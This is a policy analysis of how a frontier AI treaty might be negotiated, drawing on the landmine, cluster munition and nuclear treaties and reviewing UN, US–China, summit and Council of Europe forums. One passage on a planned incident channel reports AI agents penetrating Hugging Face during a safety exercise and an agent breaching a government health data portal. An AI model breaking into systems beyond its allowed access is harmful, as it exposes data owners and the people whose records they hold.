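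A frontier AI treaty might fare better than the talks on autonomous weapons. Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), say that arms control is more likely to succeed the more desirable and feasible an agreement is. An agreement on autonomous weapons did badly on both counts, because major armies wanted the weapons and inspectors could not easily check their use. An agreement on frontier AI is more feasible, at least for large training runs. It could also become more desirable if leaders came to see an uncontrolled system as a danger to their own country.

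*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, offers nuclear energy as a model. Governments spread its peaceful use while controlling the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs, and they could control chips for AI in a similar way. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* replies that AI has too many uses and that people can download and copy many advanced models. This is a strong objection to controlling AI in general, but a weaker one to limiting the largest new training runs, which still need thousands of chips.

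Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI and international law, drew a more mixed lesson from nuclear history in a 2019 article on military AI. He argued that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help achieve arms control. He also warned that accidents would make promises of human control largely inadequate. The Geneva talks only partly support his hopes for experts, who helped states agree on a description of the weapons but could not persuade the main objectors to support a treaty.

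Recent work has focused on how to verify AI agreements. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Three days after the Review Conference ended, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which proposes turning broad safety goals into specific claims that each side can check. The paper acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. *Treaty-Following AI*, a more speculative article, suggests that developers could build AI agents to obey treaties, which might make some otherwise impossible agreements feasible.

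For now, the pessimists have the stronger case on a full treaty. Better inspection helps only governments that want a limit, and MIRI's own researchers say there is no political will for their agreement. The Geneva talks are a weaker guide to smaller agreements. Lamberth and Scharre stress that even partly successful arms control can improve stability and reduce harm, and MIRI's plan includes a gradual version that begins with transparency. The United States and China could, for example, declare their largest data centres and let each other check a few of the declarations. They would then learn whether the checks work before either had to give up a training run.

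## What is a treaty worth without the holdout states?

A treaty without the holdout states is worth what its members give up, plus any change it causes in the states outside it. Members of the landmine and cluster munition treaties gave up a good deal, because many of them had made or stored the weapons. No member of the 2017 nuclear ban had a nuclear weapon to give up. The effects on outside states are harder to establish for all three treaties, and the war in Ukraine has weakened some of the best evidence of those effects.

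### Canada and landmines, 1996–1997

In 1996 the CCW's states parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to Ottawa to plan a worldwide ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Only states that had endorsed a declaration calling for urgent treaty talks could take part, and 75 came, according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by challenging them to return within 14 months to sign a treaty.

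They met the deadline. Governments worked on the text in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels in the first half of 1997 and adopted it in Oslo on 18 September. In December, 121 states signed it in Ottawa. Ten other governments, including Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, helped Canada.

To negotiate in Oslo, a state first had to sign a second declaration promising to conclude a ban by the end of the year; other states could only observe. The rules let two-thirds of the delegations change the text, though they never held such a vote. The United States wanted a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have slowed the treaty's entry into force. The treaty included none of these, and the United States did not sign. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have blocked the whole text until it got these changes.

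### Norway and cluster munitions, 2007–2008

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives over a wide area. Many fail to go off on impact and kill civilians later. Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in 2006, but the CCW's Review Conference a few months later could not agree to negotiate about them. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start its own talks.

At the first meeting, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban by the end of 2008. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. Norway drafted the text with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. After each conference, this small group decided which suggestions to include. It avoided putting disputed wording in square brackets, so an opponent could not keep a weak alternative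 in the text simply by proposing it.

Dublin had the same two-thirds rule as Oslo, and again nobody needed it. The declarations at the start probably mattered more than the voting rule in both cases. Governments that had publicly promised a ban had little reason to obstruct one, and those that opposed a ban had mostly stayed away.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
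| Leading states | Canada, with ten others | Norway, with six others | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa |
| First meeting to adopted text | October 1996 to September 1997 | February 2007 to May 2008 | March to July 2017 |
| Two-thirds voting rule | Unused | Unused | Used |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 | January 2021 |
| States parties in 2022 | 164 | 110 | 68 |
| Main absentees | China, Russia, United States | China, Russia, United States | All nine nuclear-armed states |

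### What happened to the weapons

By 2022, members of the landmine treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, or 99 per cent of their declared stocks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for both treaties, reported these totals. It had found no report of a member using cluster munitions since 2008.

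Compliance with the landmine treaty was good but incomplete. Ukraine, a member, still held more than three million mines years after its deadline for destroying them. Evidence also emerged during the war that its forces had scattered some around the city of Izium while Russia occupied it.

Production also fell. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s campaigners listed about a dozen that still made them or might do so, all outside the treaty. The holdouts kept tens of millions of mines, and Russia had the largest stock.

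The holdout states have differed in how much they use mines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School and Human Rights Watch wrote in Just Security (2023) that the United States had used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in an attack in Yemen. Russia has used both weapons on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine, which never joined the cluster munition treaty, has also used cluster munitions.

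### How a treaty might reach outsiders

Campaigners say that weapons bans influence states that never signed them mainly through stigma. Once most of the world has outlawed a weapon, a holdout that uses it faces condemnation and may decide that the weapon is not worth using. Charli Carpenter argued in World Politics Review that the bans had "dramatically altered even the behavior of nonsignatories".

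A treaty can also affect holdouts through money and supplies. Members may not make or transfer the weapons or help anyone else to do so, which removes suppliers and customers from the market. Some governments also forbid investment in the manufacturers. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, gave up the business in 2016, saying that US approval for foreign sales had become difficult to get. The US government had recently held back deliveries to Saudi Arabia because of civilian casualties in Yemen.

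Allies can also apply pressure. The cluster munition treaty requires members to discourage other states from using the weapons. Because most NATO countries joined, American commanders planning a joint operation had to consider what their partners could lawfully do.

It is plausible that treaties restrain states that don't join them, but much of the evidence is correlation. An army may stop using a weapon because it has a better one, or because it is fighting a different kind of war. The United States spent most of the years after 2003 fighting insurgents, against whom weapons designed for massed troops and vehicles were less useful. A third factor, such as a public campaign against a weapon, can also produce both the treaty and the restraint. Belgium banned investment in cluster munition makers in 2007, a year before the treaty on those weapons existed, so the campaign explains that law better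 than the treaty does.

Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, points out that the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons in which states had no military interest. The landmine and cluster munition treaties did more, since several members gave up weapons their armies had planned to use. But the governments that needed these weapons least were the most likely to join, so comparing members with holdouts exaggerates what membership achieved.

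A fairer test of the stigma is what governments do when they need the weapon again. In May 2023 Docherty could cite NATO states' refusal to give Ukraine cluster munitions as a sign of the stigma. Two months later the United States began supplying them because Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. In November 2024 it also agreed to supply anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine had joined the treaty banning them. Stigma did not prevent the transfers, though it may have affected the terms, since Washington asked Ukraine for assurances about where it would use the weapons.

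### The nuclear ban

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed a similar path through the UN General Assembly. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. After a review of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in 2015, 123 states voted the next year to negotiate a ban. They finished in four weeks of meetings. On the last day, one state voted against the text and another abstained, so a strict consensus rule would have blocked it.

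The talks went quickly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away. None has joined since, and nearly all the countries that rely on American nuclear protection have stayed out too. No state has dismantled a warhead because of the treaty. Its members did commit to helping victims of nuclear tests and cleaning up contaminated land, which can do some good without the holdouts.

Supporters believe that the treaty has strengthened the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Carpenter suggested that it may have influenced the five permanent members of the Security Council, who declared in January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had repeated it in June 2021, so the treaty is not needed to explain the declaration. The declaration also did little to restrain Russia.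 Within two months, Putin had invaded Ukraine and put his nuclear forces on higher alert.

### The states that left

Five countries near Russia have since left the landmine treaty, and one of them has left the cluster munition treaty too.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
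| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland gave as their reasons, in a joint statement in March 2025, that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their soldiers needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland, which has by far the longest border with Russia of any NATO country, made a similar case. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, which does not provide for suspension.

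These departures are the clearest evidence that holdouts can weaken a treaty from outside. Russia never joined and used mines extensively, and its neighbours concluded that they could no longer safely go without them.

Still, the five were a small fraction of the membership, and Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. The states that left gave notice and waited six months, as the treaty required. This suggests that they had regarded it as binding, since they would have had no need to withdraw from a treaty they thought had no force.

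The withdrawals from the landmine ban are a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 1997, the ban's supporters could argue that landmines had modest military value. That argument would be hard to make now about drones that keep working when the enemy jams their signals, and Russia's neighbours would be among the governments under most pressure to keep them.

### Calls to leave the CCW

Calls to move the talks to another forum began within hours of the Review Conference's end on 21 November 2026. Løvold, the campaigner who reported on the last night's bargaining, wrote that governments serious about the problem would now have to pursue rules elsewhere. In Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Stop Killer Robots had identified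 the General Assembly as a possible forum before the conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The Red Cross wanted states to act on October's vote in New York but named no forum.

No government is known to have acted on these calls by early December. In 2006, Norway had its announcement ready on the day the CCW talks failed. Carpenter wrote after the 2021 conference that a separate process needs a state willing to host and pay for it, which the supporters still lack.

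The states most likely to lead a treaty process outside the CCW have so far chosen to stay in it. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that, before the conference, seven states proposed holding 25 days of negotiations during 2027. Six of them, including Austria and Mexico, had been in the leading group for at least one of the three earlier bans, so they know how to run a process outside the CCW. But the seven proposed a CCW protocol, and when that failed they accepted a mandate for two more years of work in Geneva, which gives them a respectable reason to wait until 2028.

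Human Rights Watch urged states as early as 2022 to leave the talks, arguing that reluctant governments could stay out at first and join later. Some governments did this with the landmine treaty. Finland and Poland, the last European Union members to join, did so only in 2012, and both have since left. States that join late add to a treaty's membership, but their commitment may be weak.

### Frontier AI without the United States or China

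Landmines harm the people who live near them, so each country that gives them up makes a particular place safer. Some AI risks work the same way. If fifty governments agreed not to let their police or welfare offices use AI in certain ways, their citizens would benefit whatever the United States and China did.

The danger that worries supporters of a frontier treaty most is different, because one developer's mistake could harm everyone. In that case the value of a partial treaty depends on how the risk is spread among developers. Suppose that there are ten, that each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a worldwide disaster, and that the chances are independent. The total risk is

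1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

A treaty that removed the risk from eight of them would bring the total down to

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 per cent.

Suppose instead that the two leaders have a 4 per cent chance each and the eight followers 0.1 per cent each. The total is about 8.6 per cent, and removing all the followers' risk lowers it only to 7.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real developers copy one another, so their chances are not independent. But frontier AI looks more like this second case, so a treaty without the United States and China would mainly bind the followers.

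It could still reduce the risk in a few situations:

- **The members control something the leaders need.** A mine is simple enough for many countries to make, so cutting off supplies has limited effect. Advanced chips depend on a few firms such as ASML and TSMC. If the countries that host those firms joined, they could make sales conditional on safety rules. They would need to withstand American and Chinese retaliation, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, depends on the United States for its defence.
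- **The members are important customers.** Companies might accept outside testing to keep selling in a large group of rich countries. This would work for models on the market, but not for a dangerous model that a company used only internally.
- **The followers might catch up.** A treaty signed early, while its members had little to lose, could stop new competitors from entering the race and keep developers from moving data centres abroad. The two leaders would then have fewer rivals to worry about if they later wanted to slow down.

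If the United States joined a treaty and China did not, the treaty would bind the leading country, but perhaps only for the six months or so that MIRI's researchers expect its lead to last. American leaders would then face the same choice as Poland and Finland did, and would probably leave. If China joined and the United States did not, the leading developers could carry on. The treaty would help only if American companies used their more secure lead to be more careful, which it could not require them to do.

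Stigma is a doubtful substitute for getting holdout states to join an AI treaty. Landmine survivors attended the negotiations to ban the weapon and could show what it had done to them. A training run has no visible victims, at least until something goes badly wrong, and millions of people find the resulting model useful. AI companies depend on investors, customers and scarce researchers, any of whom might object to a practice that most governments had outlawed. Their objections could influence a firm more quickly than diplomatic criticism influences an army, but the firm would weigh them against very large profits.

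### Treaties that wait for named states

A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets out when it becomes law. Negotiators can try to avoid binding only the followers by using it to require ratification by the leading states. The simplest clauses require only a set number of ratifications, from any states. The landmine treaty needed 40, the cluster munition treaty 30 and the nuclear ban 50. Such treaties can take effect quickly, but possibly without the countries that matter most.

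The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 listed countries have ratified it. The list includes every participant in the 1996 negotiations that had nuclear power or research reactors, so it covered every country then thought able to build a bomb. India objected to this pressure to join and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

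Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had avoided one veto, but the treaty's terms let any of 44 states block its entry into force. Thirty years later it is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

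The treaty has partly succeeded. From 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test, and the treaty's monitoring stations, which operate provisionally, detected all six of its explosions. Other causes contributed to the restraint, since the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. But governments cannot use the treaty's on-site inspections until it enters into force, so they have no agreed way to settle a suspicion about a small explosion.

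A frontier AI treaty that took effect only after both the United States and China ratified it would reassure each that it would not have to stop alone. But either country could block the treaty indefinitely by not ratifying it, and other governments could use the delay as an excuse for doing nothing themselves.

Older treaties include ways to start without the holdouts. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself, so willing governments did not have to wait. An AI agreement could do the same for some of its provisions. Reporting and inspections could start among the first members, while limits on training would take effect only after both leading powers had joined.

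The Kyoto Protocol on climate change based its entry into force on a share of emissions instead of a list of named states. It needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States refused to ratify, Russia's ratification was enough to bring the protocol into force in 2005. Negotiators on AI could similarly require a share of the world's advanced computing capacity. But the treaty could then take effect without a holdout only if the other countries together had enough capacity to meet the threshold. If one country hosts more than half of that capacity, a threshold of 50 per cent gives it a veto even though the treaty doesn't name it.

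## Which forum could produce a frontier AI agreement?

No existing forum brings the United States and China together with a mandate to write binding rules on frontier AI. The two governments set up their own dialogue only to exchange views. Nearly every country attends the UN's new AI meetings, but those meetings have no authority to negotiate a treaty. The General Assembly could grant that authority by majority vote, or a group of willing states could write a treaty on its own, but the United States and China could ignore either effort.

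### The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, without a vote. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish one report a year. Their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts both bodies to civilian AI and requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

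The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

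- AI offers benefits but also carries many kinds of risk.
- Countries have very unequal access to computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights need protection, and so do children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these concerns a limit on the most capable models. In the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), which looks for common ground in the national statements, concludes that governments disagree even about whether human rights belong in the discussion. It argues that universal access to AI is the one theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

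The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger task. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review, states may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. Even if the consultations succeed, the Dialogue will have a weaker mandate than the Geneva expert group received in 2023, when states asked for the elements of an instrument.

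The panel could be more useful than the Dialogue, because many governments have no institute that can judge a frontier model. The panel's preliminary report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. But the panel reviews existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test a model before release or to demand information from a company.

Both bodies are restricted to civilian AI, which would make either one a poor fit for a frontier treaty, since a hospital and an army can use the same model. Guterres told the July meeting that AI "does not respect that line" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

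### A mandate from the General Assembly

The General Assembly could vote to negotiate an AI treaty and set a date for the talks, as it did for the nuclear ban. No state could veto the decision. But recent voting suggests that the majority would be much smaller than the 163 states that supported talks on autonomous weapons.

In November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets report 42. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes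 military uses. The United States and the European Union objected. The Russian technology site CNews lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors, so some of the 57 may have been objecting to the sponsors as much as to the text. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

A divided vote can still lead to a treaty. In December 2019 the Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to draft a convention on cybercrime, also a Russian initiative. The United States and the European Union had opposed drafting it but joined the negotiations. The drafting committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if efforts at consensus failed. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote.

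Western governments voted against starting the cybercrime talks but still took part, which weakens the argument that powerful states will boycott any negotiation they voted against. These governments stayed because they could still shape the text. They also had an older European convention to use as a model, and every government wants to catch criminals. A frontier AI treaty would restrict companies that the American and Chinese governments regard as national assets, so both governments would have less incentive to stay and negotiate.

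The two governments also disagree about whether the UN should have this role. In a Security Council debate in September 2026, the American representative rejected global management of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation, CNews reports. The Council can make decisions that bind every state, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

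On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders and ministers asked for something more ambitious than the existing UN bodies. The Finnish presidency's page for their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 names from the European Commission and 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

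The United States and China were not among these first signatories. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc counts 21 countries, perhaps counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed. The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities crossed certain thresholds.

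The most original part of the leaders' proposal is the power to convene states when an AI model crosses a set threshold. The Geneva expert group meets for a fixed number of days a year, whatever happens in between. Under the proposal, a test showing that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own might bring governments together within days. For that to work, someone would have to define the threshold and run the test, and the developer would have to report the result. The call leaves these arrangements open, along with the institution's membership and voting rules.

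The leaders' call was easy to sign because it gave no date and used "explore", an even weaker verb than the "elaborate" that delegates accepted in Geneva two months later. Türkiye's foreign minister endorsed the statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" less than three weeks after Türkiye said on the record in Geneva that references to control created no new legal standard for weapons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN but said the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

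Guterres added a deadline in November, when he asked states at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados to establish a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. His successor will inherit this deadline, and states face no penalty for missing it, as with the deadline for autonomous weapons.

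Scholars disagree about the value of a new institution. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a central AI organisation with many separate forums. They argued that a central body could have more political weight and stop governments from choosing whichever forum suits them, but that it could also be slow and hard to change, and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They warned that locking in a bad structure might be worse than having many separate ones. In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues thought that strengthening and coordinating existing bodies was the most realistic course, because competition between states would hinder an ambitious new one.

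The CCW supports the warning about bad structures, because its members would need consensus to drop the consensus rule. The founders of an AI institution should therefore settle its voting rule before the first dispute.

### Washington and Beijing

The US–China dialogue is the only one of these forums devoted to what the two leading countries can agree on alone. The two governments announced it after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of it. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". Both say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and to hold the next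 exchange in November.

Several statements followed that month:

- On 10 November or shortly before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
- On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account.
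- On the same day Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).
- On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create certain common safety mechanisms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He did not describe them in the remarks it quotes.
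- Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The last of these is much looser than what campaigners were seeking in Geneva that week, though it sounds similar. Bessent also described it as a rule that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. That would seem to allow a commander to launch a single drone to search for a target, since one drone is hardly a major operation and the commander is involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

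It is also unclear whether the formal round planned for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting. The two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even so, the United States has agreed to things with China that it has refused at the UN. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the Trump administration voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. The change of president explains part of the difference. But Trump's government has now agreed with China, at least orally, on human involvement in military decisions while opposing "globalist" rules. So a government that dislikes international organisations may still want an understanding with its main rival.

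The incident channel is the most concrete part of the plan. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo thinks one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. In recent cases elsewhere, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff to the work.

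Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the US-China relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both see risks in slowing down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. A dispute like this could interrupt the AI talks, and no other state would be in the talks to revive them.

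### Summits and the Council of Europe

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China both signed a declaration recognising the possibility of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted later summits. No state can block a summit declaration, because governments that dislike it just don't sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025. The New Delhi summit produced another voluntary declaration in February 2026.

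The summits have no permanent membership or mandate, and each host can change the subject. Within three years, their focus moved from catastrophic risk towards investment and development. They did help create a network of government institutes that test models, and they sponsored an international scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. These results would be useful to treaty negotiators, but the summits have never tried to negotiate a treaty.

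The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already written an AI treaty that non-members can join. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, so no single government can prevent it from taking effect.

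But the convention would not regulate most of what worries supporters of a frontier treaty. It exempts national security and defence, as well as research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large training run would normally fall within the research exemption, although a test in which agents broke into a hospital's records might not. Each party can either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or choose other measures that meet the convention's aims.

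China took no part in writing the convention, and the Trump administration seems unlikely to ratify it. States could add a protocol on frontier models later, but the convention is about rights, and the organisation behind it has no inspectors for data centres.

### A treaty among willing states

The signatories of the September call could also negotiate a treaty themselves, as Canada and Norway did with their partners on landmines and cluster munitions. They could adopt two-thirds voting from the start and admit only governments that accepted the goal. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, defended this kind of initiative in July 2026, saying that countries did not have to wait for all 193 UN members before protecting children from AI. According to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), she told another audience that week that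 agreement among all 193 was "almost impossible".

The September group has some useful members. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are centres for data and investment. But Japan and South Korea, which are also important to the chip industry, were not among the first signatories. As of early December 2026, no government was known to have offered to host negotiations on a frontier AI treaty.

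A coalition could also have a competitor. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. If one group of states writes rules with Western partners and another writes them with China, companies and governments could choose the less demanding rules, which is the forum shopping that Cihon, Maas and Kemp described.

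Britain may try to avoid such a split. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its leaders can meet quickly. But it works by consensus, and its communiqués are not legally binding. A G20 meeting could endorse an agreement that the two countries had already reached, or tell officials to start drafting one, but it is poorly suited to negotiating details such as how to inspect data centres.

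### The forums side by side

The table applies five tests suggested by the Geneva talks to each forum as it stood in early December 2026.

| Forum | Can one state block a result? | Are the US and China inside? | Does the mandate name a binding result? | What if talks stall? | Technical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue and panel | Probably, on "common understandings" | Both are UN members | No | The Assembly reviews both bodies from 2027 | 40 experts, with no power to test models |
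| General Assembly mandate | No | Both are members but could stay away | It could, but no such mandate exists | The Assembly can vote | It would have to be built |
| Institution proposed in the September call | Undecided | Neither signed at first | No | Undecided | Verification is a stated aim |
| US–China dialogue | Yes, either side | Yes | No | None agreed | High, if both use their testing institutes |
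| AI summits | No, but it can refuse to sign | Both have taken part | No | The next host can try again | A network of testing institutes |
| Council of Europe convention | Not its entry into force | The US has signed, China has not | Yes, on human rights | Ratifying states can go ahead | Limited |
| Treaty among willing states | Not under two-thirds voting | Probably not | It would | Members can vote | Depends on who joins |

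The forums without a veto either leave out at least one of the two powers or let it stay away easily. Changing the voting rules therefore cannot help a frontier AI agreement the way it might have helped the Geneva talks, because a limit on training needs both powers' consent. Other states mainly affect how much the two would have to give up by agreeing.

### Starting with two states

One route would begin with a US–China understanding and open it to other states later. The two governments would first set up a working incident channel and adopt domestic reporting rules. Next, they could compare how they test models before release, as Bessent suggested, and agree on a short list of dangerous abilities. They could then check each other's declared data centres. They would wait until after that to write down a limit and invite other states to join, beginning with those that host chipmakers and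 large data centres.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent. The largest powers settled the hardest question first, which gave the wider negotiation something definite to work on. In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other governments then secured changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and it entered into force less than two years later.

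The main objection is legitimacy, because two governments would be writing rules for about 190 others, many of which bear the risks without having any of the leading companies. The rules might also favor those two governments, since a ceiling on training would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect. The nuclear treaty caused lasting resentment for a similar reason. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and frustration over slow disarmament later drove the campaign for the 2017 nuclear ban.

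The two powers could reduce the problem by letting other countries amend the draft while it is still open, and by sharing incident warnings with them. They could also offer the access to computing power and skills that most governments asked for at the July Dialogue. Access would probably win more support than another invitation to be consulted, but it would be expensive, and it conflicts with Trump's wish to keep the American lead. On 20 November he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers.

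A more basic difficulty is that a hotline may never lead to an agreement on limits. It helps both sides without restricting either, so they could keep it for years and never discuss limits.

### Starting with everyone

The rival route would begin with a framework treaty that sets general duties, and later protocols would add specific limits. The General Assembly would open negotiations, perhaps after its 2027 review, and a conference of all states would adopt the treaty. Every country would have a voice from the beginning, and a legal structure would already be in place if an accident changed opinion in Washington or Beijing.

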